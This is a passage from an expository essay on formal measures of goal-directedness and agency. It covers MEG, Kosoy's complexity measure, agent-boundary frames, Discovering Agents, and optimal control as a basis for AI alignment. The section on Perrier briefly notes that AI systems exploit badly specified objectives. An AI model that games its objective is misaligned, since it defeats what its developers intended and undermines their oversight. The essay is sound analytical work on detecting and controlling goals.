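This requires a prediction, and "the system acts optimally" would be too strict, since a clumsy agent can have a goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of expected utility that a policy could reach. For each level, they take the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible in every other respect. In a Markov decision process, these are the soft-optimal policies π_β, which choose an action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ). Here Q is the value of the action, including later rewards, and β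 sets how reliably the agent picks better actions. The score uses whichever β predicts the observed policy π best:

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(action) − log(1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions, n is the number of actions available at each, and the expectation is over what π actually does.

In their example, a mouse smells cheese to its left or right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Obtaining the cheese has a utility of +1, and missing it −1. The best-fitting β is log 2, which reproduces the mouse's behaviour exactly. The average log probability of its choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or one bit, which is the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

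The link with KL control is clearer if the score is split into two parts:

MEG = KL(π‖random) − KL(π‖best-fitting π_β)

The first part is the amount of steering, measured against random actions instead of the passive dynamics. The second part is the steering that the goal fails to explain. A system can therefore steer a lot and still have zero MEG. For example, if the token starts at a random place on the ring, it uses 0.37 nats of steering at every step, but its MEG is zero for every utility function that depends only on its position.

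Fitting β to the behaviour also keeps the score from depending on the units of utility. With β fixed at 1, doubling every utility would change the average log probability for a perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, so the mouse would seem to want the same cheese more. When β is fitted, it halves and the score stays the same. Reversing the sign of the utilities doesn't change the score either, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple fix: making the score negative if the system does worse than chance.

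They also prove that a system can't score above zero for a utility function that its decisions don't affect. They further prove that if decisions can influence a distant outcome only through some intermediate state, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate state as towards the outcome. An observer who suspects that a system has plans for next week can therefore look for evidence in what it steers towards tomorrow.

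### Results in a grid world

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff along the top row. On 30% of moves, wind also pushes it up one square. The agent's reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

One experiment extended the goal from one square to as many as four. It scored an optimal policy for each version against both the true reward and the best utility function that a small neural network could find.

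| Squares in the goal | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly falls as the goal gets bigger, because more policies do well by accident. Yudkowsky's optimization power also falls, since a larger target takes fewer bits to hit. The scores in the right-hand column don't fall, because an optimal agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the agent's moves better than the true reward does.

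The network's search found a best score of 34.3, which is lower than the 37.8 for one particular utility function. The true best score can't be lower than that, but the search can stop at a local optimum, so MacDermott and colleagues treat its results as lower bounds.

In another experiment, the agent acted optimally except for a share of random moves. With 10%, 50% and 90% random moves, it scored 2.4, 0.20 and 0.008 for the true reward, and 26.1, 2.9 and 0.09 for the best utility function found. The drop from 37.8 to 2.4 looks severe for an agent that still makes the best move at least nine times in ten, but the assumed pattern of errors probably explains part of it. Under a soft-optimal policy, disastrous mistakes are far rarer than slight ones, whereas random moves are as likely to send the agent over the cliff as slightly off course, and only a low β can accommodate such mistakes.

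The score also depends on which variables the observer allows as goals. If the utility function can refer to the system's own actions, any policy without randomness gets the maximum score, which is the triviality problem again. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. If the observer leaves out a variable that matters, the score can be too low. For example, the token on the ring might be a guard on patrol, and the observer would easily detect its goal if the utility function could refer to the direction of movement. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that a low score is not evidence for or against a goal.

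### Subtracting the complexity of the goal

Another way to rule out contrived goals is to measure the length of their descriptions. Yudkowsky's test for attributing preferences to a system was whether doing so shortens the total description of its behaviour. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has defined a numerical measure based on a similar idea.

Kosoy's measure uses a complexity C, a weighted sum of the length of a program, the memory it uses and the logarithm of the time it takes. Taking the logarithm of the time makes a search through 2ⁿ possibilities count about as much as storing an n-bit answer. A policy has a goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and beliefs ζ about the environment such that every policy π′ that does at least as well satisfies

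C(π′) ≥ KL(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g

ζ₀ is a standard set of starting beliefs that favours simple environments, so the KL term measures how far the attributed beliefs depart from ζ₀. If the beliefs and the goal together take 500 bits, and no policy with complexity below 800 does as well, then g is at least 300.

Contrived goals fail this test. A utility function that rewards exactly what the policy does is about as complex as the policy, so g is close to zero. The linear controller also scores about zero, because the rule u = −0.618x is at least as short as the cost x² + u². A strong chess program could score highly, since the rules and aim of chess are short, but playing well takes a lot of stored knowledge or a lot of search.

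Kosoy notes that, for a fixed goal and fixed beliefs, g is essentially Yudkowsky's optimization power, with policies as the outcomes and 2^(−C) in place of the default distribution. Complexity therefore offers an answer to where the default comes from.

Another version ignores time and memory and counts only the length of the shortest program. Changing the programming language then changes g by at most a constant, whereas it can completely change Legg and Hutter's ranking of agents. The constant might still be larger than the g of a simple system, so small scores mean little. Like Legg and Hutter's measure, this version is a definition rather than a procedure, because it relies on shortest programs.

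### Agent or device

In 2018, Laurent Orseau and co-authors proposed a test that gives a probability instead of a score. As MacDermott and colleagues describe it, the test uses Bayes's rule to compare the hypotheses that a system is an agent and that it is "just a device". Under the agent hypothesis, simpler utility functions have a higher prior probability, and the system usually takes the best action but sometimes a random one, which is the kind of error the agents in CliffWorld made.

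Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese in ten trials out of ten. An agent that wants cheese and takes the right direction 90% of the time would do this with probability 0.35, while a device that turns at random would do it with probability 1/1,024. The likelihood ratio is therefore 357 to 1 in favour of the agent. If the agent hypothesis takes eight more bits to describe, its prior odds are 1 to 256, and the probability that the mouse is an agent after the ten trials is 58%. Five more successes would raise it to 96%.

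But the device need not be random. It could follow the rule "turn towards the smell", which makes the same predictions as the desire for cheese. If the rule is three bits shorter, it stays eight times as probable as the desire, however many trials the observer runs. To tell the two apart, the observer needs a situation in which their predictions differ, such as a wall that forces the mouse to walk away from the smell to reach the cheese.

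### Distance from an ideal agent

Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, measures a system's agency by how close its reward function is to an ideal agentic objective. This objective combines curiosity, which drives an agent towards things it can't yet predict, with empowerment. Kapelko argues that it covers the usual instrumental goals, those that help with almost any final goal. For example, acquiring resources counts as empowerment, and self-preservation counts as both curiosity and empowerment.

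The comparison first standardizes both rewards to remove differences that don't affect which policy is best. It divides each reward by a measure of its size, so that units don't matter, and removes terms that cancel from step to step, like x² − x′² in the linear example. The costs x² + 2u² and x² + 2xu + 3u² differ only by such a term, so without discounting the distance between them would be zero, which is correct as long as the motor stays the same. If the motor doubles in strength, the term no longer cancels and the two costs have different optimal gains, so the distance between two goals depends on the plant.

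A more serious problem is that the distance measures which goal a system has, not how strongly its behaviour indicates a goal. A controller that held a room at exactly 20°C through every disturbance would be far from the ideal, because its reward has nothing to do with curiosity or empowerment. Kapelko also estimates that agentic functions make up a vanishingly small fraction of all reward functions, but the calculation only measures a tiny region around one function in a space with many dimensions, and would give about the same fraction for any other function. Kapelko attributes the result mainly to the properties of such spaces, and grants that the definition of an agent rests on "rather weak formal grounds".

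### Whether goal-directedness can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of this kind can be objective. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's cases concern goals that an agent cannot reach or cannot fail to reach. If there is no cheese in the grid, wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. The same goes for a stone that craves cheese but can't move, and for a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it turns. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the theorem about influence may cover the stone, but they think the answer for the black hole depends on how one models the choice.

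MEG is zero in all three cases if the utility function depends only on the result. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so the only prediction is that the mouse acts at random, and that prediction can't beat chance. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed. This is true, but it isn't a problem if the score measures evidence, because nothing the mouse does could be evidence for or against its having the goal.

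Their argument about *granularity* is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. We could keep adding conditions to each description without end, and the mouse's behaviour so far would fit many of the resulting descriptions equally well.

Defenders can reply that a measure of *how* goal-directed a system is doesn't have to determine *which* goal it has. Infinitely many cost functions make a gain of 0.5 optimal, but the gain is still 0.5 and some of those cost functions are still simple. Similarly, if ten utility functions predict the mouse's behaviour equally well, MEG is the same for all ten. However, the score depends on which utility functions the observer considers, as in the example of the guard on patrol. So granularity is a decisive objection to reading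 off a unique goal, but a weaker one to measuring goal-directedness relative to a stated list of candidates.

Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid. If they compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects it to do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese could be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. Working out such mutual expectations soon takes too much computation to be practical. An observer could treat the second mouse as part of the first one's environment and calculate a score as before, but the score might not predict anything once the second mouse changed its strategy.

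Rajcic and Søgaard don't think looking inside the system solves the problem. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. But the experiment shows only that these classifiers couldn't identify the task from raw weights. Testing each network on a few examples from both tasks would probably have revealed which one it had learned, so the result is a better argument for studying behaviour than against measuring goals.

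They also cite El-Gaby and co-authors, who found that cells in the brains of mice track progress through a task. They take this to mean that an animal can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. That would be unsurprising in control theory. Given the result of each action and the cost-to-go, which measures how much of the task remains, a controller can act optimally without a separate record of the goal.

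Rajcic and Søgaard expect defenders to concede the theoretical point but keep the measures as practical tools. They would accept this if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions are appropriate. That may be objective enough. The speed of a train also depends on a frame of reference, but observers who agree on the frame get the same number. However, physicists know exactly how to convert a speed from one frame to another, while nobody has a rule for converting a score from one list of candidate goals to another.

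Observers can narrow the list of candidate goals by deliberately changing the environment. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) alters agents' environments in controlled ways, gives the agents tasks with several goals, and probes their internal representations. Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to run realistic simulations of many interacting agents and watch for features such as persistence, without ascribing any mental states. But an observer must have some idea of what a system is persisting in before recording that it persists, so a list of candidate goals is hard to avoid even in these simulations.

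## Where the controller ends and the plant begins

An observer can score a mouse's goal-directedness only after deciding which variables are the mouse's choices. Passive dynamics, empowerment and the cost-to-go likewise depend on where the observer draws the boundary between controller and plant.

### One room, several controllers

Suppose a Gaussian disturbance with a variance of 1 affects the heated room's temperature every hour. The amount of steering (the KL divergence from the passive dynamics), in nats, is then half the squared difference between the next hour's expected temperatures with and without the controller.

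If the room is at 15°C, its temperature an hour later would average 14°C without heat and 18°C with the feedback heater, so the steering is 8 nats, or 11.5 bits. But an observer could also treat the constant 2 degrees of the heater's output as part of the room, as if they came from a radiator that nobody can turn off. Or the observer could treat the whole device as part of the room and the person who sets the dial as the controller.

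| Controller | Passive dynamics | Bits of steering at 15°C | At 20°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole heater | No heat | 11.5 | 2.9 |
| Only the response to the thermometer | Constant heat | 2.9 | 0 |
| A person who leaves the dial at 20°C | The heater running as set | 0 | 0 |

The temperatures are the same in every row.

The boundary can also move on the sensor side. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) considers a program that learns to play a video game from downscaled screen images. The downscaling can count as part of the environment or part of the agent. The program learns the same way in both cases, but the optimal value function (the cost-to-go with its sign reversed) generally differs.

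Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, with rewards of 1 and 0, and an agent with only one action. If the environment hides which situation the agent is in, there is a single state worth 0.5. If the agent's own processing hides it, there are two states, worth 1 and 0, and an estimate of 0.5 is wrong for both.

The best result an agent could achieve can also depend on where we draw the boundary between agent and environment. Suppose the agent has two actions, and the hidden difference determines which one earns a reward of 1. Guessing earns 0.5 on average. That is the best possible result if the blur belongs to the environment, but only half the best possible if it belongs to the agent.

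### Swapping the two sides

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as any rule that gives the probabilities of the next action after each history of actions and observations. An environment is a rule that does the same for the next observation. Swapping the words "action" and "observation" therefore turns every agent into an environment.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* defines an agent's plasticity as how much its observations can influence its actions, and its empowerment as how much its actions can influence its observations. It proves that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and vice versa. It then speculates that a system is an agent if and only if it has some of both. By that criterion, if the thermostat is an agent, so is the room, because the room's temperature responds to the heater and affects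 what the heater does next. The criterion excludes a machine that ignores its inputs, but it always classifies a system and its environment the same way.

### Agents inside the world they steer

*Embedded Agency* contrasts the characters Alexei, who plays a video game, and Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on. Alexei sees the game only through a screen and affects it only through a controller. Emmy has no fixed input and output channels, is too small to hold a complete model of the world, and is made of parts that the world can change.

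The Bellman equation suits Alexei. Its minimum compares the results of different actions, as if the action could vary while everything else stayed the same. Emmy's choice is itself a fact about the world. Writing the heater's rule into the room's dynamics gives x′ = 0.4x + 12, which has no action left to choose. (Flint's optimizing systems start from this closed description, so they need no line.)

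Demski and Garrabrant show how an agent that reasons about itself as part of the world can go wrong. Their agent can take either $5 or $10, wants as much money as possible, and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it found a proof of the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing", it would take the $5. The part about the $10 would then be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that about a statement, one can prove the statement itself. So an agent that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the $5.

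Control theory can represent some of the ways the world alters a controller. For example, an engineer can add the charge of the thermostat's battery to the state, with its own dynamics. But some rule for choosing actions has to stay outside the state, or there is no control problem left.

More intelligence doesn't remove the difficulty. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, considers every computable environment, but AIXI itself is not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the world contains a second AIXI, the true environment falls outside the class the first considers. Guarantees that assume the true environment is in that class then don't apply.

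### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, conclude that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a frame of reference. They start from four conditions for agency, and argue that each needs a separate commitment:

- **A boundary.** Someone walking with a stick can count the stick as part of the body or as part of the surroundings.
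- **Being the source of its actions.** A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it is not the source of its fall, but this verdict depends on which causal variables the observer includes.
- **A goal.** One can describe a broken thermostat that always outputs 20°C as having the goal of setting the room to 20°C, so the observer needs a principle for excluding empty goals.
- **Adaptation.** A fixed policy responds differently to different inputs, but always in the same way to the same input. Whether it adapts depends on which changes count.

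Abel and colleagues argue philosophically and leave a formal proof to later work. They claim only that *some* cases get different verdicts about the source of actions in different frames, which is weaker than their conclusion about every measurement of agency. Even if every measurement needs a frame, some frames may be better than others, and they suggest that one could choose frames by predictive power. The three rows of the heater table predict the same temperatures, so we can't choose between them by prediction alone, but an experiment could help. If unplugging the heater also stops the constant 2 degrees, that is a good reason to count those degrees as part of the device.

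Some researchers want the system to determine its own boundary. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) warns that if defining an agent always requires another agent outside it, the result is an infinite regress. *A Matter of Time* (2026) defines a biological system as autonomous if it regenerates the constraints that make it what it is. A cell, for instance, rebuilds its own membrane. This definition gives a physical reason to draw the boundary around the cell, but it helps little with artificial controllers such as thermostats, which rarely maintain themselves.

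### Adapting when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental test in which a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as a purpose-built plug, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

In their main example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right, and slips the opposite way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. A mouse that chooses right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time, and one that chooses left gets it 30% of the time. If experimenters change the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, the two figures swap. A mouse that has had the chance to learn this starts choosing left.

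Further experiments distinguish decisions from goals. If the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, a decision rule that was adapting for the sake of its consequences stops responding to where the cheese is. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a means to getting the cheese.

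Kenton and colleagues prove that such experiments recover the correct diagram of decisions and goals under five assumptions. These would be hard to meet with a real mouse, because they require, among other things, that agents always respond optimally and that experimenters can impose any relationship between a variable and its causes.

One of the assumptions also means that if a person and a robot share the same utility, the method counts all their decisions as belonging to one agent. The number of agents also depends on how detailed the diagram is. In one type of reinforcement learning, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts their rewards. A detailed diagram of this system contains two agents, because the actor follows the critic's advice while the critic tries to predict accurately. A coarser diagram contains only one. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) similarly argues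 that a system can have collective agency even when its parts are much simpler.

If the diagram leaves out a real decision, the method can label that decision's effects as decisions instead. Kenton and colleagues accept that the results depend on the choice of variables. So although no one has to name the controller in advance, someone still has to list the variables.

A response on the forum LessWrong, *discovering agents*, suggests calling such systems "consequentialists", since most readers already have their own idea of an agent. This name would also make it less surprising that the definition excludes an ordinary thermostat, which doesn't adapt when someone makes its heater cool the room.

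### Who is the agent when the gain is fixed?

Comparing two controllers on the same problem shows what adaptation adds. The dynamics are x′ = x + bu, where b is the strength of the motor, and the cost per step is x² + u². One controller is given the current value of b and recomputes its cost-to-go whenever b changes. The other follows the rule u = −0.618x, which its designer calculated for b = 1. Both start from x = 10.

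| Motor strength b | Recomputed gain | Total cost with recomputed gain | Total cost with fixed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.618 | 161.8 | 161.8 |
| 2 | 0.414 | 120.7 | 146.4 |
| 4 | 0.236 | 105.9 | Infinite |
| −1 (reversed wiring) | −0.618 | 161.8 | Infinite |

The two controllers behave identically in the first row, but only the recomputing one passes the test in the other rows. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) makes a similar distinction: "A process has a program; an agent has a policy generator."

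However, the recomputing controller also follows one fixed rule, which takes both x and b as inputs. A device that stored the four gains would pass the same four tests without calculating anything. Whether a controller has changed its policy or only applied a larger one depends on what counts as the policy. Abel and colleagues make this argument about adaptation.

The fixed gain still suits its original motor because the designer chose it for that motor. If the wiring had been reversed during the design, the designer would have chosen −0.618. Kenton and colleagues therefore count a thermostat *together with its creation process* as an agent. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces once training has stopped, because changing that policy would require retraining.

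The designer is the agent if the question is why the gain is 0.618. But if someone reverses the wires after the designer has left, the designer's competence doesn't help predict what the device does. An engineer who checks the device every month would make the combined system adaptive again, but only to changes it can survive for a month. Who counts as the agent therefore depends on when the change happens and who can still respond to it. This seems better than a single verdict because it shows which changes the system can correct.

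### Authority over the control loop

A device can also take on the designer's role. Eslami and Yu distinguish *autonomy*, which is acting without outside intervention, from *agency*, which is authority to change how the system chooses its actions. A thermostat with a fixed rule can be fully autonomous but have no agency. Their five levels are cumulative, and the heated room can illustrate each one.

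| Level | What the system can change while running | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | It always adds 0.4 degrees of heat for each degree below 20°C |
| 2 | Its parameters and memory | It learns how fast the room leaks and adjusts the 0.4 |
| 3 | Which available strategy or tool it uses | It switches to a planner when a cold night is coming |
| 4 | How its components connect | It adds an estimator for the temperature of the walls |
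| 5 | Its goals and design | It replaces the 20°C target |

A system's level depends on where we draw its boundary. A fixed thermostat is at level 1, but a system that includes both the thermostat and an engineer who retunes it every month is at least at level 2.

More authority can make a system less stable. Eslami and Yu simulate a system that is stable under either of two controllers but can become unstable if it switches between them too fast. Their theorem guarantees stability if the average time between switches exceeds ln ν/(γ − a), where γ is how fast deviations shrink, ν limits how much a switch can increase the measure of deviation, and a is the part of γ that adaptation uses up. Without adaptation, this minimum was 1.30 seconds, close to the limit of about 1.2 seconds in the simulation. If adaptation used up half of γ, the minimum would double to 2.60 seconds.

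Delays and changes of goal or structure all reduce the same stability margin. Different parts of a system may control them, so no part can generally guarantee stability alone. The stability condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Eslami and Yu acknowledge that its constants may be hard to establish for systems such as large language models.

Level 5 causes a different problem for measures of optimization. A thermostat that can choose any target can reduce its deviation to zero by adopting the current temperature as its target, which makes it useless for its original goal. Eslami and Yu restrict new goals and designs to an admissible set that someone fixes before the system starts, so even their highest level has a designer outside the loop. *A Matter of Time* goes further for organisms, describing "open-endedness" as rebuilding the variables and norms that define future viability.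 An optimal control problem can't represent this without a larger state space that already contains the new variables.

### Optimal control as a basis for alignment

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that optimal control should be central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Perrier thinks much alignment research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to compare or generalize. Control theory would require researchers to specify what they are steering, what they can measure and which disturbances they expect. They could then try to prove that a system stays within safe limits. Agent foundations usually treats the AI as the controller, but here the AI is the plant and its developers are the controller.

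Perrier's simplest example treats training a model as a linear control problem. The state is the model's weights, the action is an update to them, and the output is a score such as toxicity. A Kalman filter estimates the weights from the scores, and a regulator corrects them.

The obvious objection is that real models have billions of weights and behave in highly nonlinear ways. Perrier replies that stochastic and robust control are designed to handle uncertainty, and that approximate models can still provide useful safety bounds. Another objection is that AI systems exploit badly specified objectives. He replies that every method based on optimization has this problem, and that control theory can plan for the worst case.

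Recht (2026), in *At least it's an ethos?*, is much less optimistic. Most problems with long horizons can't be solved exactly, and noisy measurements make them harder still. Approximation leaves engineers unsure whether they have solved the original problem. Even the standard linear-quadratic controller loses its robustness when it has to estimate the state. Recht cites John Doyle's example of an optimal controller that can become unstable if the model is slightly wrong. Recht still considers optimal control a useful framework for tuning a design, but attributes real robustness to engineering experience, simulation and pilot programmes. *Maximum Principles* (2026), an earlier post from the same course, says the usual recipe is to write down a model of the system and its goals, then optimize.

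Alignment lacks those two inputs. Developers can read every weight, so in one sense they know the state exactly, but they don't know which weights produce acceptable behaviour in every situation. Perrier's example assumes a known linear relation between weights and output, and its cost function for training penalizes distance from a target set of weights. Anyone who knew those target weights could load them instead of training. Worst-case planning doesn't solve this either, because it protects only against errors within a stated range, and someone has to know that the true objective lies within that range. Perrier's argument is stronger where developers can state and measure the limits, such as how much computing power a system may use.
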